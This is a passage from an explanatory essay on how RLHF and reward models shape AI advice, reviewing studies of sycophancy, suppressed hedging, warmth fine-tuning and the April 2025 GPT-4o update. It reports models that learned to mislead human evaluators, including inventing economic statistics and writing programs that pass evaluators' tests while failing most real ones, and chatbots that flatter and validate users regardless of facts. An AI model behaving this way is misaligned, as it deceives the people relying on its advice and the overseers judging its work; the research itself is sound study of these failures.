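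Three in five raters preferred the wrong answer, so the reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the model gave the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time before training (odds of 1 to 4), it gives it about 94 per cent of the time afterwards (odds of about 14 to 1), although only 60 per cent of raters preferred it.

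The table shows how often the model gives the wrong answer after training, for other preferences and penalties. Before training, the rate is 20 per cent in every case.

| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

As the top row shows, the same training would have almost eliminated the wrong answer if 60 per cent of raters had preferred the right one.

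The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the best policy. In practice, developers fit reward models to limited data, and training only approximates the best policy. The value of β is invented and has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Training also does much less damage if the model was already nearly always right. A model that began by giving the wrong answer once in a thousand times would end up giving it about 5 per cent of the time.

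The least realistic assumption is that the model has only two answers. Suppose instead that it gives a confident right answer 5 per cent of the time, a confident wrong one 20 per cent of the time and a hedged right one 75 per cent of the time. Raters prefer the confident right answer to the confident wrong one by 60 to 40, and otherwise choose as before. With β = 0.1, training raises the share of confident right answers to 93 per cent, lowers that of wrong ones to about 6 per cent and almost eliminates hedged ones. Accuracy rises from 80 to about 94 per cent, but almost all the model's answers are now confident, so a user who receives a wrong one gets no warning.

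A 60–40 split between raters may not reflect considered preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot, especially on questions of value. If their choices were purely random, the split would move towards 50–50 and the reward gap would shrink. But in the two RLHF datasets the paper examined, the inconsistent choices leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot distinguish such a lean from a considered preference, and training amplifies both.

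Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of the result. Training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, the trait is positively correlated with exp(reward / β). Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so larger values mean stronger training. When training is weak, the effect depends on whether answers with the trait have a higher average reward. When it is strong, a few wrong answers with exceptionally high rewards can make wrong answers more common, even if wrong answers have a lower average reward.

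They tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a false answer or challenged a correct one. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that gave the correct facts, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that went along with the user's error earned the higher average reward. They then had a model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N that needs no further training. As N grew, the model endorsed the error more often on those questions and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

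### Whether people are misled

A wrong answer that earns a high reward does no harm if people can still see that it is wrong. The founding experiment for this view, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people could still tell. It compared how accurately they judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, on two tasks with reliable answer keys.

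In the first task, reading comprehension, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

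Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the general one on votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how their evaluators checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot had typically run two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

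In all three cases, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but accuracy hardly improved. The table gives the share of answers that evaluators misjudged and the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Judged wrongly, before RLHF | Judged wrongly, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
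|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They worked at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. Accepting a wrong answer here resembles overreliance, although the evaluators were paid to judge answers and had no decision of their own to make.

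The evaluators' comments help to explain the change. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments often had obvious flaws, such as starting with a defence of one answer and ending with a defence of the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that evaluators checked for first. One program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. For the same problem, the program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

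Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with a better reward, given only when the answer matched the answer key or the program passed every test. The models became more accurate and misled people far less. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. On the reading task, people were misled less partly because the model explained its answers poorly. The reward covered only the final answer, so the model never learned to argue well, and many evaluators said they were unsure. Users of such an adviser would not face persuasive errors, but they would also have little reason to believe its correct answers.

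### Faults in the experiment

The experiment's importance depends on whether ordinary RLHF produced these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on it and found serious problems in its code. During training, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, too little text remained to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage. Because the model seldom had enough information to determine the right answer, and the reward model had no way to identify it, training could improve only how plausible the argument sounded.

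Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. They then kept the other changes but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original pattern.

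They didn't repeat the training for the task-specific reward or for programming, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether people find them easier or harder to spot than the errors it made before training.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators have no time to check long documents. That is true of many raters, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the passage from the model, which had to choose an answer and argue for it even when it couldn't know which was right. Still, chatbots often give advice without the relevant facts. Suzy's chatbot may not have known that her spouse was in poor health. A rater reading its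 answer would have known no more, and would probably have rewarded a clear recommendation.

The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after RLHF, and the critique doesn't change that. But it undermines the inference from these models to commercial chatbots, whose developers would try to avoid such faults. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on paid raters' choices. The experiment's figures are best read as evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has access to the truth.

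### What reward models prefer

Human raters can misjudge an answer, and a reward model can add to the error by mispredicting which answers raters prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined these mispredictions in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They then compared the versions people preferred with the versions reward models scored higher. The reward models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. For jargon and for vagueness, the conflict exceeded 50 per cent, which is worse than chance.

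Vagueness is a particular problem in advice. In one of the examples, the specific answer says that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. It sounds just as confident, but a reader could hardly disprove it or act on it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may go unpenalised in training data because they are so hard to falsify.

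They traced some of these biases to small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters picked that one 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one used a list, they picked the list 65.5 per cent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average, while the reward model clearly favoured them. The reward model appears to have treated features that often accompany good answers as if they made answers good. A bias can therefore grow before the chatbot's own training begins, and that training can amplify it further. This is stronger evidence against automated approval than against human approval, because people asked directly often preferred the plainer version.

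### How training changes expressed confidence

The bias against hedging, unlike the bias towards jargon, does seem to begin with people. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 on exam questions. Without special instructions, their answers almost never included expressions of confidence or doubt. When prompted to include them, most models used more phrases of certainty than of doubt, and 47 per cent of the answers expressed with certainty were wrong. The researchers then looked for the cause in RLHF. Models used more expressions of certainty after RLHF, and a reward model gave hedged answers lower scores. In the human choices used for training, raters penalised doubtful answers but did not particularly favour emphatic ones.

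This is enough to mislead users. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on the AI nearly 90 per cent of the time, whether the opening was emphatic ("I'm certain it's") or plain ("The answer is"). When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time. People read the absence of a hedge as confidence, so training that merely removes hedges has much the same effect as training that adds assurances.

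Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one then at the top of a public ranking. They put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others plain. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average. This is the same situation as in the invented example, with a reward model in place of the rater.

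Chatbots still hedge too little to warn people reliably. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that the models in its tests hedged only 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers, against 11.1 per cent of their right ones, and that 40.2 per cent of unhedged answers were wrong. Judging whether an answer was right by its wording scored 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a question left out something essential and the models answered anyway, they were wrong about half the time, and only 5.7 per cent of those answers first stated an assumption or noted what was missing. These figures describe finished models, so they cannot show how much of the problem comes from RLHF. A model may also fail to hedge because it has no good estimate of its own reliability.

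### Whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training

Defenders of alignment training reply that the fault lies in poor reward signals, not in alignment training itself. Both the mathematics and the experiments support them. Optimisation amplifies whatever the reward favours, so it spreads a wrong answer when raters lean towards it and suppresses that answer when they lean against it. Shapira and colleagues reduced agreement with users' errors wherever the reward favoured correction. Wen and colleagues found that training with a reward based on correctness misled people far less. Chandna and colleagues obtained a large gain in accuracy from a reward model built on ordinary human preferences, once it had access to the passage.

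Developers can also repair a reward model after training it. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hedged from plain answers and removed it, which reduced the bias against hedging. The models then preferred plain answers on questions where they could rank right answers above wrong ones, and hedged answers where they couldn't, which is close to what a careful adviser should do. The repair barely affected their general performance. Other repairs have only partly worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one, and conflict with the human majority fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Repairs can also overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that several recent models, whose developers had tried to stop them favouring long answers, now scored correct answers lower for being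 long.

Another option is to replace human raters with AI judges. Shapira and colleagues say their results support feedback based on written rules or supervision by other models, because it need not inherit the raters' biases. But an AI judge can have its own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges, which chose the more flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

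The reply is right about the method, but the method helps least where people most need advice. A developer can reward correctness in mathematics or programming because an answer key or a test exists. Wen and colleagues had a key for their reading task because several people had earlier answered each question without a time limit. No such key exists for whether someone should leave a marriage, and the key for a pension decision depends on facts that the rater and the chatbot may both lack. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, but a developer must first establish that the belief is false. Training that rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately has the same limit, because someone has to know how often the model was right.

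Even a good reward can leave users with fewer but more convincing errors. Suppose an adviser's accuracy rises from 49 to 72 per cent, as in the repaired experiment, while the share of its wrong answers that people accept rises from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as in the original one. Out of 100 answers, people would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and about 20 afterwards. The adviser would be safer to follow overall, but its users would be worse at noticing when it is wrong. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different setups.

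## Agreement and warmth as sources of trust

Users who cannot check an adviser's facts can still notice how it treats them, and both sycophancy and warmth may raise their trust. Sycophancy is agreeing with users, or validating them, more than the facts or the case support. Warmth is the friendliness and good intent that users perceive in how an adviser speaks. Either can occur alone. Suppose the man with the blood-pressure tablets hopes to hear that he can stop taking them. The reply "I can see you're fed up with these, but please talk to your doctor first" is warm but not sycophantic, while "Yes, stop taking them" is sycophantic but not warm. Raters may approve of both traits, so RLHF can strengthen them together, and they are hard to separate in experiments.

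### How often chatbots side with the user

Sycophancy is hard to recognise within one conversation, because a user who was in the right would receive much the same reply. It is easier to spot when someone also asks the opposite question. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is likely to give an affirming answer whether the user asks if films are getting longer or shorter. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, applied a similar check to 1,591 quarrels, each told once from each side. With no special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties of blame in about a quarter of them.

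Advice on personal decisions can't be checked against a correct answer, so *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with people. The researchers collected 3,027 requests for advice that humans had already answered, in popular Reddit replies or professional advice columns, and measured how often an answer explicitly endorsed what the asker had done. Among human answers that took a side, 39 per cent endorsed it. The final version, published in *Science* in March 2026, covers 11 models. On average, a model was 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

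That figure almost certainly means percentage points. In the chart that The Decoder reprinted, even the least agreeable model, Mistral-7B, is 38 points above the human rate, and the most agreeable is 55 points above. The average model therefore endorsed the asker in nearly nine out of ten answers that took a side. But in the 2025 preprint, a typical model explicitly endorsed or rejected the action in only 885 of the 3,027 cases.

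In a harder test, also reported in the preprint, Cheng and colleagues gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had voted to be in the wrong. The models told these people that they were not at fault 51 per cent of the time. A Reddit vote is an imperfect standard, and the researchers note that their human answers probably reflect American norms. Still, if a chatbot sides with about half of the people in this group, its answer gives any one of them little information about their own case.

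A chatbot's endorsement is weak evidence that a user is right if the chatbot also endorses many users who are wrong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong in a quarrel with her sister, and that her chatbot endorses 90 per cent of users who are right and 51 per cent of those who are wrong. If it endorses her, the probability that she was right is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.51), or about 64 per cent. The same endorsement from a friend who endorses 90 per cent of people who are right and only 10 per cent of those who are wrong would raise the probability to 90 per cent. She should therefore give the chatbot's endorsement much less weight than the friend's, but she can do so only if she knows how often each endorses people who are wrong.

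### Trust after one conversation

Cheng and colleagues ran experiments to test how such endorsements affect people, with more than 2,400 participants in the final version of the paper. In one, 804 people read a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the narrator and read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half of them used a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and the other half used one that did not.

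In the live conversations, people with the agreeing chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than people with the other one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The written replies had larger effects, at 62 and 28 per cent. In both experiments, participants rated the agreeing adviser's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. According to the final version, they also placed more trust in its performance and morals. In Mayer and colleagues' terms for trust in people, agreement made the adviser seem to have more competence and integrity, although it is evidence of neither.

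In the written dilemmas, people gave higher ratings to advice that was worse by the crowd's standard. The live conversations are harder to judge, because the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel. But they found that the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person less often and considered that person's point of view less, which may explain why fewer people wanted to make amends.

The results held when the researchers controlled for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they do not depend on a small group of unusually gullible users. They also held whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, which suggests that agreement can increase trust even without a friendly tone. But the comparison group had read criticism, so the gap in trust could have arisen because agreement raised it, because criticism lowered it, or both.

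### What disagreement costs an adviser

Naveed and Fain included a default version of GPT-5.4-mini for comparison, which helps to separate these explanations. They wrote system prompts for three other versions. They told the accuracy-first version to judge claims on their merits, keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and remain respectful. The mildly agreeable version looked for reasons why the user might be right and criticised only gently. The strongly agreeable version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

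All four versions had about the same amount of knowledge, as the table shows, but they differed widely when a simulated user repeatedly challenged their answers to factual questions.

| Version | Exam questions right, no pressure | Factual questions right after repeated challenges | Quarrels in which it cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
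| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The researchers then assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss content moderation on social media, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the default. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The two agreeable versions did not differ significantly from the default on any of these ratings.

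In this experiment, making the adviser less agreeable than its default reduced trust, but making it more agreeable did not increase trust. One reason may be that the default was already very agreeable. On three sets of questions with two possible answers, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 50 per cent expected from an adviser that ignored the opinion.

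The participants were discussing policies on which reasonable people differ. They never saw the accuracy scores, which came from separate tests, so they did not knowingly choose an inaccurate adviser. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their prompts changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

People changed their opinions in about 37 per cent of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6 per cent of those with the default. On questions this open, losing some confidence may mean the conversation was useful, but people still trusted the adviser less.

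### Three weeks of agreement

People who use a chatbot for advice usually return to it, so a single conversation may be a poor guide to how trust develops. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. They assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI adviser, or to a group with no AI. Those with an adviser had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something questionable, so uncritical support could do harm.

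All three advisers ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. To make the neutral one, the researchers had the model write an answer and then used a second pass to remove any validating language. Comparison with this neutral adviser isolates the effect of agreement better than comparison with a critical one, although removing validating language probably removes some warmth too.

Each week participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, among people with the sycophantic adviser than among those with the neutral one. The effect was small, but it appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect ran through other measures. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted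 for 59 per cent of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent and feeling good for 34 per cent. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 per cent.

Greater certainty did not explain the effect, since people with the sycophantic adviser were not significantly more certain of their views than people with the neutral one. They seem instead to have grown attached to the adviser because it made them feel understood. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the researchers assigned people to advisers at random but could not assign them to feel understood. Someone who liked an adviser for another reason might also have said that it understood them.

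Mizrak and colleagues propose that this feeling can nevertheless turn into a belief about accuracy. They call this a social intelligence reliance halo, in which a user who thinks "this AI understands me" assumes it is also knowledgeable. In their experiment, participants who saw the AI as more socially perceptive also rated it as more authoritative and reliable. But participants gave all these ratings after the interaction, so the belief that the AI was reliable could have come first.

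Participants in the three-week study also reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic adviser's suggestions. The researchers analysed the conversations and found its advice more self-focused and less considerate of other people. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people to rate the support they had received from a sycophantic or a neutral adviser. The sycophantic adviser scored higher for understanding, validation and clarity about what to do next, but not for practical information. These users seem to have valued its support without finding it more informative.

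In another experiment, 500 participants talked briefly to all three advisers, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The majority, 54.6 per cent, chose the sycophantic adviser. They were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging adviser more often said that its advice was the most objective, so some users can evidently notice the difference.

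A follow-up with 1,099 people suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism in their comparison group. In the follow-up, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic adviser did not blame the other person in a conflict more than people who talked to a neutral adviser, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. However, Cheng and colleagues measured a different outcome, which was how far people thought they were in the right.

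### Why an agreeing adviser seems unbiased

Evidence from political conversations suggests that users often don't notice when an adviser is taking their side, though noticing might help them protect themselves. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it. They then talked to a chatbot that had no special instructions, was instructed to validate their beliefs, or was instructed to challenge them.

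Short conversations with chatbots that validated people's views made their positions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. People saw the challenging chatbots as highly biased. They preferred the validating ones and saw them as unbiased, even though those chatbots presented the facts one-sidedly. To someone who already supports gun control, a list of facts in favour of it probably looks like a fair summary.

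Rathje and colleagues also tested which part of the agreement had which effect, and found that the one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while the validation made them enjoy the conversation. If that is right, users would enjoy a chatbot less without its compliments, and might trust it less, but its selection of facts would still mislead them and influence their opinions almost as much. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* noted that the work had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

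Some of its findings may not generalise. The validating chatbots led participants to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but the three-week study found no such effect. An agreeable chatbot can also bring people's beliefs closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people leaning in opposite directions on a decision talked to a default chatbot that was measurably sycophantic. Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about what other people would choose were 0.11 standard deviations closer together. They had apparently learned something about other people from the chatbot despite its flattery.

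### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether training a model to sound warmer changes what it tells people as well as its tone. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer with more empathy, informal language and validating phrases while keeping its meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: GPT-4o, a small and a large Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer than the originals.

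Both versions of every model then answered questions with known answers. Fine-tuning for warmth raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the same questions. For example, a user might say that she feels down and that she thinks the Earth is flat. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, on average.

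| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

According to the paper's summary, the increase was 10 to 30 points. Averaged over models and tests, however, it exceeded 10 points only when the user expressed sadness or a false belief, which is when a person seeking advice may most need correcting.

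Four checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models, except the smallest, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all of them refused harmful requests about as often. A general loss of ability therefore does not explain the errors, and a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without extra training, also made them less accurate, though the effect was smaller and inconsistent.

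For the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, depending on the model and the type of question. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not by itself cause the extra mistakes.

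The experiment does not fully separate warmth from agreement, because the warm answers contained validating language. A model trained on them may have learned to validate people's beliefs along with their feelings. The researchers suggest that human writing also encourages this, since people often soften the truth to be kind.

The study also measured the models' accuracy, not users' trust. Raters judged how warm the answers sounded, but nobody used the answers to make a decision, so the study does not show whether people would act on more of the warm models' mistakes. If people trusted a warm model only as much as the original, they would still receive worse advice, and trusting it more would add to the harm.

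### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May, it wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy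 in check.

The second explanation also describes how the update passed its checks. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it scored well on standard evaluations and a small group of users liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. Given the experiments on agreement, the users' approval should not have reassured the company. OpenAI added that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

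Users' later reactions show why a company might hesitate to correct the problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that the new model was colder, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It then made GPT-5 warmer and reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. The people who complained may not represent most users. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

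### The case for a warm adviser

Warmth may still be useful, because an adviser can help people only if they tell it the relevant facts and keep listening. In the research that Zaino described, people were more willing to tell an AI about embarrassing financial mistakes than to tell a human adviser. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which many young people find it easier to discuss their mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor. People may simply feel less judged by software, so neither finding proves that warmth is the reason. But a chatbot that sounded judgmental could easily lose this advantage.

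Warmth may also help people persist with something difficult, as Manzini and colleagues suggest with their friendly calculus tutor, or listen to unwelcome advice. If an accurate adviser seems disrespectful, users may leave before it can correct anything. They may well go to a worse one, since Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the agreeing chatbot.

The little evidence on persistence gives the argument only limited support. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how long people talked to their four advisers, with averages ranging from 3.28 exchanges per discussion for the strongly agreeable version to 3.57 for the accuracy-first one. In their second study, 198 people were asked to write two emails, get feedback from one of the versions and revise. People with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 to 9 for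 the others, but only the difference from the mildly agreeable version was significant. The quality of the final emails did not differ. These participants were completing short tasks for pay, so the results can't show whether someone would return every week to an adviser that often disagreed with them.

The three-week study was long enough for benefits to appear. Participants with the sycophantic adviser felt better after conversations, and found them more helpful, than those with the neutral adviser. But by the end they were no more open to being wrong, and their emotional well-being was no better. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people.

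The argument is a better defence of warmth than of sycophancy. A doctor can comfort a frightened patient and still tell him to keep taking his tablets. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on similar conversations, such as those in which skilled therapists kindly disagree with their clients, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either method would work.

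### What developers report about sycophancy

Developers reply that they now measure sycophancy and train models to avoid it. They publish some of their evidence in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In the GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, OpenAI reported that the rate of sycophancy on prompts designed to provoke it had fallen from 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o to under 6 per cent. In early measurements of real conversations, the rate fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it has released many newer models since.

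Independent figures for a later and smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, are less encouraging. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the default version validated the user in 78 per cent of its answers and accepted the user's assumptions without question in 50 per cent. When users said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematical work, the model gave more positive feedback on it in 95 per cent of the comparisons that had a clear winner. These numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because they include all validation, some of which users deserved, and because GPT-4o judged the answers.

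In the same tests, the accuracy-first prompt alone reduced the share of answers that accepted the user's assumptions from 50 to 20 per cent, and the share that validated the user from 78 to 50 per cent. But Naveed and Fain's participants gave that version lower trust and satisfaction ratings, so a developer that used the prompt might get lower ratings too. A developer that judges its models by how much users like them therefore has a reason not to use such a prompt.

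In 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, sycophancy was most common in relationship advice, and users sometimes pushed the model to validate them. A test that records only a model's first answer would miss the effect of this pressure, because the model may give honest advice at first and abandon it when the user objects.

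## Advice tailored to the user's circumstances

A chatbot can also gain trust by tailoring its advice to facts about the user. This gives people a better reason to trust it than flattery does, at least in principle, because a chatbot can flatter anyone without any such facts.

The case for tailoring is that advice that ignores a person's situation is unreliable for that person, even if it is sound on average. A standard answer could mislead the man with the blood-pressure tablets if he has had a stroke, or Suzy if her spouse is in poor health. An adviser that takes such facts into account gives better advice, which is a good reason to trust it more.

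The argument against trusting advice more because it is tailored is that users seldom see what an adviser would have told someone else, so they can't tell whether their details changed the advice. A reply that begins "Given your history of stroke" sounds considered even if the rest is the standard answer. The adviser may also have misunderstood the details. In either case, tailoring would make the advice seem more reliable without making it so, and users would be wrong to trust it more.

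### Changing the advice or rewording it

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a 2008 scheme from health communication, by Hawkins and colleagues, that distinguishes changing advice from rewording it. Content matching changes the substance of a message to suit the recipient, such as giving a smoker who has already quit once a leaflet about avoiding relapse. Contextualisation presents the same substance in a familiar setting. A chatbot that tells an electrician that high blood pressure strains his arteries as excess voltage strains a circuit is only contextualising, because it would give a plumber the same medical advice.

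One way to tell the two apart is to keep the question fixed, change one fact about the user and compare the recommendations. Adding the stroke should change the answer about the tablets, while adding the man's trade should change only the wording. But a changed recommendation isn't always better. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, for example, it was debatable whether a gender label should have altered the investment advice. Judging tailored advice therefore requires a standard for how much each fact should affect the recommendation.

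### Scoring tailored advice about money

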